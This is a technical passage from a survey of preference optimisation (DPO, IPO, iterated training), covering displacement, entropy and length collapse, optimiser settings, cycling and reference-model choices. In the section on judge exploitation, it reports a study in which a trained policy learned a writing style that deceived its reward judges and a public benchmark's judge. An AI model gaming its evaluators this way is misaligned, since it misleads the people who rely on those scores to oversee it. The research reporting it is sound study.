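The arithmetic is simple. Let $c$ be the log-probability lead that the reference model gives the rejected response. The margin has to exceed $c$ before the order changes, so the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the DPO loss on it is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$:

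| Lead of the rejected response, $c$ | Loss needed with a beta of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.474 |
| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

With a lead of 20, the margin of 13 from the opening example still gives a loss of 0.241, but the rejected response remains about 1,100 times as likely as the chosen one. Leads of this size are common because every extra token lowers a response's probability. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer and each token lowers its log-probability by one unit, the extra length alone produces a lead of 50.

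The study also calculates that perfect training would have ranked well over 90% of pairs correctly in most cases, and calls the shortfall an alignment gap. That figure is unreliable because it depends on beta and on an assumed agreement rate. If all the annotators agree on a pair, the ideal ratio between the two probabilities is infinite, so the calculation substitutes an agreement rate just below 100%.

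Low ranking accuracy may do little harm, because Tang and colleagues found it a poor predictor of how well a policy writes. In the ranking study, accuracy and win rate rose together while a Pythia 2.8B model stayed close to its starting weights. As the model moved further from those weights, accuracy and the loss on test pairs kept improving, but win rate fell. A developer who picks a checkpoint by loss or ranking accuracy can therefore pick one whose win rate has already fallen, and has to judge new samples to detect this.

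### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. It is $-\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$, averaged over the tokens the model writes, and it is zero when the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 1. In the four-token example, entropy starts at 1.06. Rejecting the unlikely token lowers it to 0.84, and rejecting the most likely token raises it to 1.20.

In maths, Lanchantin and colleagues found that entropy dropped sharply in semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, even while the average response length stayed stable. The effect of the rejected responses alone would instead suggest that online training keeps the output varied. Offline DPO showed no such drop, but they measured entropy on the sampled training responses, which in offline training come from the starting model, so a collapse in the trained policy could have gone unnoticed.

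The chosen half of the pair probably explains much of the fall in entropy. In the example, raising the probability of the most likely token by one step cuts the entropy from 1.06 to 0.86. When a model's usual answers are mostly right, online training keeps making them more likely. Some of the fall is desirable, since a policy that stops making mistakes has fewer answers to spread its probability over. But with right-or-wrong rewards, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which preserves the variety among them. A policy that settles on one way of solving each problem has therefore lost more variety than the objective requires. It also produces fewer usable pairs, because its answers to a given prompt are more often all right or all wrong.

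Entropy fell less in their chat runs. They suggest this may be partly because a reward model's graded scores allow gradual improvement. They also tried adding an entropy bonus to the maths loss, with several strengths and two refresh intervals, but this did not reliably solve the problem. They concluded that keeping entropy stable is "non-trivial".

### Response length

Responses can get longer or shorter during training. In the chat runs, the reward model scored long answers higher, and responses grew. In the maths runs, responses sometimes became very short, and accuracy on held-out problems fell when they did. This was more likely when Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model frozen or sped up training.

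They trace the collapse to the starting model, whose answers were either very short or very long. The shorter ones were more often correct, so the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones, and the policy could lower its loss by shortening all its answers. This works until the answers are too short to contain the reasoning. In stable runs, answers gradually got longer.

This explains why length might drift downwards, but not why refreshing the reference prevents it. A frozen reference ought to hold the policy back. Displacement is one possible explanation, since Razin and colleagues often found that their worst pairs had a short chosen response and a long rejected one. Nobody seems to have tested the connection.

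Length normalisation can make the problem worse. Each token of a 100-token answer then has ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer, so training reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones. Lanchantin's team found GRPO less stable with this normalisation and saw a similar bias towards short responses when they added a normalised likelihood term to DPO. However, Leng and colleagues used length-normalised losses in all their GroupDPO runs, and many of those runs were stable.

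### Sudden divergence and Adam's epsilon

The sudden divergence of some DPO runs probably comes partly from the optimiser. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, plus a small constant $\epsilon$. For a steady gradient $g$, the step is

$$\text{learning rate} \times \frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

With Adam's $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$, a gradient of one millionth produces 99% of a full step. DPO gradients become tiny when most pairs have large margins or nearly identical responses, and what remains is largely noise, which Adam scales up. In their maths runs, Lanchantin and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$, so the same gradient produces only 1% of a full step, while a gradient of 0.01 produces 99%. They report that this reduced collapses but slowed learning, which a higher learning rate can offset. Their chat runs kept the small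 $\epsilon$ and used a gradient-clipping threshold ten times lower.

### Does a likelihood term on chosen responses help?

The most direct remedy for displacement is to add the supervised loss on the chosen response, $-\alpha \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the ranking loss. In a small synthetic test from *Rethinking DPO* (2025), plain DPO drove the probabilities of both responses to zero, while DPO with this term raised the probability of the chosen response.

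In GroupDPO the term was essential. These are average benchmark scores for Gemma 3 4B at the end of offline training, all with a length-normalised beta of 2. The starting model scored 27.9:

| Loss | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| One random pair | 24.1 | 31.3 |
| All-pairs | 17.5 | 30.2 |
| Softmax | 16.4 | 28.9 |
| Multi-preference | 15.6 | 30.3 |
| Margin of means | 8.6 | 29.7 |

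Without the term, every loss left the model worse than before training. Olmo 3 7B degraded less with single pairs, dropping less than 3 points without the term, but with the margin of means its maths score fell to zero by the end of the run.

Lanchantin and colleagues added the same kind of term to online and semi-online DPO and saw no benefit to reward or entropy. Their explanation is that the chosen log-probabilities weren't falling, so the term had no decline to correct.

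Both findings can hold because the offline GroupDPO data came from 16 other models. The student would rarely have written those responses itself, so the rejected ones were likely to cause squeezing. The likelihood term counteracts the fall in the chosen responses' probability and lets the student imitate good answers from stronger models. In Lanchantin's runs, the chosen responses were the policy's own correct answers, which were already fairly likely and contained nothing new to imitate.

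Beta also affects how far probabilities can fall. With a standard beta of 0.1 and no length normalisation, DPO's weighting factor drops to 0.12 when the margin between two responses reaches 20. With length normalisation and a beta of 5, which Leng and colleagues also tried, the margin on two 1,000-token responses has to reach 400 for the same drop. Probabilities can therefore fall much further under the GroupDPO losses before the weighting factor becomes small.

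The source of the data can't be the whole explanation, because the likelihood term also helped in GroupDPO's online training, where Qwen3-4B-Base wrote its own responses. The term raised the best maths averages by 0.7 to 3.2 points, depending on the loss, and several runs without it collapsed after early gains. The score differences are small for these benchmarks, but the collapses are stronger evidence. Leng's team started from a base model, whereas Lanchantin's started from an instruction-tuned one, refreshed the reference model and raised Adam's epsilon. Any of these three differences could have provided the stability that the likelihood term provided in GroupDPO. Lanchantin's team found that the last two each made collapses less likely, but neither group reports testing the likelihood term with and without these settings.

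The term is also less effective than better data. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data by CHES score raised the refusal rate further.

### Losses designed to resist displacement

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the KL penalty from which DPO is derived, rather than adding a term. Let $t$ be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL penalty is the average of $f(t) = t\log t$ over responses sampled from the reference model. Replacing $f$ with another suitable function gives a DPO-like loss in which the implicit reward is $\beta f'(t)$, where $f'$ is the slope of $f$.

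The loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so it is the same whether the penalty covers all responses or just those. If the penalty covers just those, the policy can reduce it by moving each response in the data to the lowest point of $f$ and giving the spare probability to unseen responses, which are not penalized. For $t\log t$, this point is $t = 0.37$. As long as some unseen response has at least as high a reward, the solution cuts the probability of every response in the data, chosen or rejected, to 37% of its original value or less. Pipano's team call $f$ displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

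The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. The implicit reward becomes $\beta\,\frac{\log t}{t}$, which falls steeply once a response becomes less likely. If the chosen response's probability stays fixed, DPO has to lower the rejected response's log-probability by 13 to reach the loss of 0.241 from the opening example, while SquaredPO has to lower it by only 1.9.

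They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes over the data. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the starting model:

| Win rate against the starting model (%) | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 pass | 51.8 | 50.8 |
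| After 2 passes | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| After 4 passes | 34.7 | 51.0 |

Pipano and colleagues present this as robustness, and SquaredPO clearly avoids DPO's decline, but a win rate of 51% means that training hardly improved the summaries. One reason may be that the loss gives the policy little incentive to make good responses much more common. In SquaredPO's formula, the implicit reward of a chosen response peaks at only $0.37\beta$, when the response is 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and raising its probability further lowers the reward. SquaredPO may have more to offer, since Pipano and colleagues did not tune its settings, but these offline runs show only that it prevents damage.

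## Feedback loops over many rounds: over-optimisation, cycling and collapse

In an online loop, the policy generates the responses for the next dataset. If the developer also updates the reference model to match the current policy, drift in the next round is measured from that policy. A small error in one round can therefore change what the next round learns, whereas a flaw in a fixed set of preference pairs stays the same size however long training lasts.

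### Over-optimisation

A judge's score reflects true quality plus some error, and training raises both. Early in training, most of the gain in score comes from better responses. Later, the policy produces responses that score well mainly because the judge overrates them, and true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

To see this in the running example, add a fourth response, D, which the reference model writes once in 10,000 samples. Its true reward is −3, but the judge scores it at 4. Suppose that beta is 1, each round of DPO reaches its optimum, and the result becomes the next reference:

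| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of D | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Average reward according to the judge | −0.10 | 0.39 | 1.14 | 3.32 |
| Average true reward | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −2.15 |

The first round is an improvement, and a developer who checked 100 responses would probably not see D. With a frozen reference, D would stay at 0.5% no matter how many rounds there were. Lowering beta to a third of its value would do the same damage in a single round.

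Tang and colleagues' curves have this shape, with quality rising and then falling with distance from the starting model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured over-optimisation with PPO. They used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against a much smaller reward model. In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, and ended below zero. Their KL penalty was very weak (a coefficient of 0.0001), so most practical runs would stop well short of that distance.

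### Judge exploitation

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar test with stronger models. The open model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge and labelled data for training smaller judges, which then scored policies during GRPO. When the small judges gave a score straight away, most policies eventually got the maximum of 9 from the judge they trained with, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall, although Çağatan and Akgün found KL-penalised training stable on summaries. The penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit the judge's errors, but it doesn't correct those errors.

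When small judges reasoned before scoring, the gold scores kept rising too, but Liu's team read the responses and found that the policy had learned a way of writing that deceived both the small judge and the gold judge. It also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing section, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Training with judges that compared two responses, which is closer to preference training, led to the same two outcomes.

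Checking a policy with a second judge is therefore weaker protection than it appears, at least when the second judge shares the first judge's weaknesses. The small judges in this experiment had learned from the gold judge, which probably made shared weaknesses more likely, but GPT-4.1 had no such connection.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses also isn't a good guide to how well it will hold up when policies are trained on it. The 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9 on a 100-point scale), yet policies trained on the larger judge showed the familiar fall in gold score. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), policies exploited the more accurate of two maths judges in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one. Accuracy tests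 use the kinds of answers that models normally write, whereas a policy in training gradually moves to answers that the tests never included.

### Preferring one's own output

Besides repeating its own mistakes, a policy that grades its own responses may prefer its own style. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version of this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and ran several rounds of DPO. In every pair, the chosen response came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, regardless of quality.

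When each round started from the previous round's model, the trait usually grew stronger or held steady, and in some runs it became extreme. Coherence fell only slightly in most runs, but sentences were much shorter by the fourth round. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. Repeated supervised fine-tuning on a model's own output rarely strengthened a trait.

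Roe's team used the model at the start of each round as that round's reference, so the restarted runs had both a fresh start and a fixed reference. The comparison can't separate the effects of the two. By Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum, both the restarted and the unrestarted versions would amplify the trait if beta were below 1 and every round trained to completion. Restarting probably works because each round is short and the restart discards the changes made to the model in earlier rounds.

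The problem did not first appear as a loss of variety in the output. In Roe's runs, the model's responses at first became less predictable as the trait grew. Çağatan and Akgün, who trained with an entropy bonus and no reference model, also saw entropy rise in over-optimised runs and fall in stable ones.

### The loop as a repeated formula

Over-optimisation needs a judge that makes mistakes. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show that a loop can also fail when every label reflects the annotators' true preferences. They study IPO because its exact solution is simple. If the opponents come from a distribution $\mu$, a response's average win probability is

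$$w_\mu(y) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\, p(y \succ y')$$

and the policy that minimises the IPO loss is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{w_\mu(y)/\beta}$$

This resembles the DPO solution with win probability in place of reward. Unlike a reward, which depends only on the response, a win probability also depends on the opponents.

Chen and colleagues describe a whole family of training loops with two controls, each between 0 and 1. The control $\lambda$ is the share of responses sampled from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed source $\pi_0$. The control $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference follows the policy:

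$$\mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0, \qquad \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$$

A frozen reference has an $\alpha$ of 0, and a reference that the developer replaces with the latest policy every round has an $\alpha$ of 1. (Chen and colleagues write $\beta$ for what is 1/beta here.)

### Cycling

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is rational, for example when three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B.

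Let the reference be uniform and frozen, let beta be 0.1, and let the policy start by writing A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. C's average win probability against this policy is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.62. For A it is 0.50 and for B 0.38. Dividing by beta gives exponents of 6.2, 5.0 and 3.8, and the new policy writes C 72% of the time. If each round samples all its pairs from the latest policy and solves the IPO problem exactly, training continues like this:

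| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Round 1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Round 2 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Round 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

In each of these rounds, the policy moves to the response that beats the previous leader, and after three rounds A leads again. From the sixth round on, the leading response has a probability of about 0.9, and the lead keeps passing from B to A to C. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would see an improvement every time.

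There is a balanced policy that writes each response a third of the time. Against it, every response wins half its comparisons, so training would leave it unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove that the loop moves away from this balance and keeps oscillating if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

where $a$ is the amount by which the stronger response's win probability exceeds one half, 0.3 in this case. With a frozen reference and fully on-policy sampling, the left side is 3. It drops below 1 when beta is above about 0.17. If the reference is the previous policy, the left side is above 1 for any beta, as long as some of the pairs are on-policy.

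They also prove a guarantee for preferences of any shape. The loop settles on a single policy from any starting point if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\|P - \tfrac12\| < 1$$

where the double bars measure the overall size of the departures from even odds. This is a cautious test. In the example the size is 0.52, so with a frozen reference and fully on-policy sampling, beta has to exceed 0.26, although small disturbances already die out above 0.17.

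It is less clear how often real preferences are circular. To test their theory, Chen and colleagues built win probabilities for sets of four responses from human scores in a public dataset, HelpSteer. Of the 5,042 sets they kept, 118 contained a cycle. But they compared each pair on one randomly chosen quality, such as correctness or verbosity, which makes cycles more likely than a single overall judgment would. They then applied the formula repeatedly to these probabilities without training a language model, so the experiment shows that the mathematics works on realistic inputs, but not that online DPO or IPO runs oscillate in practice.

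### Collapse

When annotators agree on a ranking, the danger is that the policy ends up giving only one answer. Chen and colleagues prove that if each round uses the previous policy as the reference, the probability of the best response approaches 1. The proof assumes that a better response does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, which is true of all Bradley–Terry preferences.

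With a partly refreshed reference, the policy stops short of that, but possibly only just. Each round's push carries over into the next round's reference with weight $\alpha$, into the one after with weight $\alpha^2$, and so on. Counting the original push, which has weight 1, the weights add up to $1/(1-\alpha)$. The loop therefore has the same fixed point as one with a frozen reference and $\beta(1-\alpha)$ in place of $\beta$. For example, a reported $\beta$ of 0.1 with an $\alpha$ of 0.9 is in effect a $\beta$ of 0.01.

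The running example, where A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, shows which control matters more. The pairs come from the policy except in the first row, and beta is 0.1:

| | Final probability of A |
|---|---|
| Frozen reference, pairs sampled from the reference | 0.75 |
| Frozen reference, pairs sampled from the policy | 0.78 |
| Reference half refreshed ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | 0.98 |
| Reference fully refreshed ($\alpha$ = 1) | 1 (0.997 after three rounds) |

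On-policy sampling has some effect because good responses are easier to tell apart when their opponents are also good. A's win probability is 0.23 higher than B's when the opponent is A or B, but only 0.15 higher when the opponent is C, which usually loses to both. This effect is much smaller than that of moving the reference. Chen and colleagues list on-policy sampling as one of the causes of collapse, but their lower bound on the best response's probability contains a factor of $1-\lambda$, so it gives no information when sampling is fully on-policy.

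Whether collapse is a failure depends on the aim. If the aim is to maximise average reward, the best policy is to always answer A. Kim and colleagues object that such a policy no longer reflects how divided the annotators were. In the example, 27% of them prefer B to A. Collapse also makes it hard to correct a judge that has overrated A, because the samples no longer include a better response for later rounds to learn from.

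### Why Bradley–Terry preferences give a different result

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, come to a much more optimistic conclusion about iterative DPO. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and use each round's policy as the next reference. Their target is the policy $\pi^* \propto e^{r}$, and they argue that every round brings the policy closer to it:

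$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{k+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_k) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

The Bradley–Terry assumption rules out cycling because it gives every response a single reward, so the DPO optimum is the same whichever opponents the policy supplies. No rewards can fit the circular example. An 80% preference needs a reward difference of 1.39, so the three differences around the circle would add up to 4.16, but they must add up to zero. The best-fitting rewards then depend on which pairs the policy samples, and Chen and colleagues report that DPO behaves much as IPO does in that case.

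However, the inequality holds only in rounds where the new policy's average reward is no higher than that of $\pi^*$. The proof assumes this because $\pi^*$ supposedly maximises reward, but a policy that always gives the best answer has a higher average reward. With a beta of 4 and a uniform start, the policy in the running example reaches $\pi^*$ in the fourth round, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. By the eighth round it has moved past $\pi^*$ to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, on its way to collapse.

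The optimistic result holds with a frozen reference, the case Kim and colleagues analysed, because every round then has the same target. Bradley–Terry preferences prevent cycling, but the policy can still collapse without a frozen reference.

Fixed demonstrations can provide such an anchor. SPIN takes every chosen response from a supervised fine-tuning dataset. Li and colleagues prove that, for $\beta \ge 1$, the policy's distance to the distribution of the demonstrations shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/\beta$ each round, even though the reference is the previous policy. The training signal disappears once the policy's responses match the demonstrations.

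### Mixed sampling and slower references

Mixing in pairs from a fixed source is the simplest remedy for cycling. In the circular example with a beta of 0.1, small disturbances shrink by 13% a round when half of the responses come from a uniform source, and by nearly half when 70% do. However, mixing leaves fewer labels on what the policy currently writes. It also seems to do little against collapse, given the small difference between 0.75 and 0.78.

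For collapse, the obvious remedy is to freeze the reference or let it follow slowly. Kim and colleagues describe another one, for methods that fit a reward model's scores directly. The developer uses the latest policy $\pi_k$ as the reference but subtracts what it has already learned from the reward:

$$\hat r_k = r - \beta\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Refreshing the reference and subtracting from the reward cancel out, since $\pi_k\, e^{\hat r_k/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, so the target stays the same in every round. As the policy improves, the remaining differences in reward get smaller. Kim's team found that these smaller differences made training more stable.

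Model merging is a compromise between old and new references. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, averaged the weights of all the policies so far and used the result as the next reference. A small optimisation on preference data chose how much each policy counted. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds, flipping some of the labels at random, and GPT-4.1-nano compared the results with the SFT model:

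| Win rate (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, previous policy as reference | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Clean labels, merged reference | 58.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% flipped, previous policy as reference | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 10% flipped, merged reference | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 50% flipped, previous policy as reference | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 50% flipped, merged reference | 50.6 | 51.3 | 50.1 |

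The drop from 61.5 to 59.7 is about the size of the sampling error on 1,000 test prompts, so it is weak evidence of over-optimisation by itself. Merging's lead of almost 9 points in the third round is more convincing. A plain average of the policies reached only 63.7 with 10% of labels flipped, so the choice of weights seems to matter. But merging helped nearly as much with clean labels, which means it does more than protect against noise. Fu and Xue didn't include a run with the SFT model as a frozen reference, so it is hard to say whether merging is better than not moving the reference at all.

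### Seeking an equilibrium

Nash learning and online IPO both aim for a Nash equilibrium rather than the highest score. In the circular example, the equilibrium is the balanced policy of equal thirds. The cycling table shows online IPO with each round solved to completion, and it never reaches that policy. A method needs to move towards the equilibrium gradually as well as have it as its goal.

INPO, which Li and colleagues include in their analysis, does this with two strengths. A small $\tau$ sets the pull towards the original reference at the equilibrium, and a larger $\eta$ limits how far each round can move:

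$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\tau/\eta}\;\pi_k^{\,1-\tau/\eta}\; e^{w_k/\eta}$$

where $w_k$ is the average win probability against the current policy. With a $\tau$ of 0.1 and an $\eta$ of 0.4, the reference in each round is one quarter original and three quarters previous policy, on the log scale. In Chen and colleagues' terms this is an $\alpha$ of 0.75 and a beta of 0.4, and the left side of their condition for oscillation is 0.75. The swings now shrink by 13% a round, while the resting point is the same as with a frozen reference and a beta of 0.1, which cycles. A moving reference is therefore destabilising only if the developer doesn't raise beta to match. Online IPO with one small gradient step per batch probably gets some of the same benefit, provided that the reference stays fixed.

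SPPO, a related method, has no pull towards the original model. Such methods often have guarantees only for the average of the policies over all rounds, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own convergence result has this limit. In the circular example, the average over three late rounds gives each answer about a third of the time, even though each of those policies gives one answer about 90% of the time. Developers normally deploy the last policy rather than the average.

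An equilibrium also doesn't prevent collapse or over-optimisation. If annotators prefer A to everything else, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to answer A every time. The judge's preferences define the game, so a response that the judge mistakenly prefers to everything else is also the equilibrium.

### Refreshing the judge

Only new information about quality can correct a judge's errors. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds. In each round, they had the gold model label pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, then trained a new reward model on the labels. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with every round, and the collapse at high KL divergence disappeared. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

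Reward models trained on the pooled preference data from all rounds performed best. Using only the newest data, or a sample of constant size from every round, was clearly better than stopping after one round but not as good as pooling. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or weights of models from different rounds was no better than using the newest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores came close to pooling the data.

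Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round never recovered from early over-optimisation, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because their output had lost variety. Starting from a point between the old and new weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. However, restarting discards whatever the policy had properly learned, except what it can relearn from the new reward model. All these models were tiny by current standards, but Roe and colleagues found the same advantage using DPO and a larger model, so it is less likely to be specific to PPO or small models.
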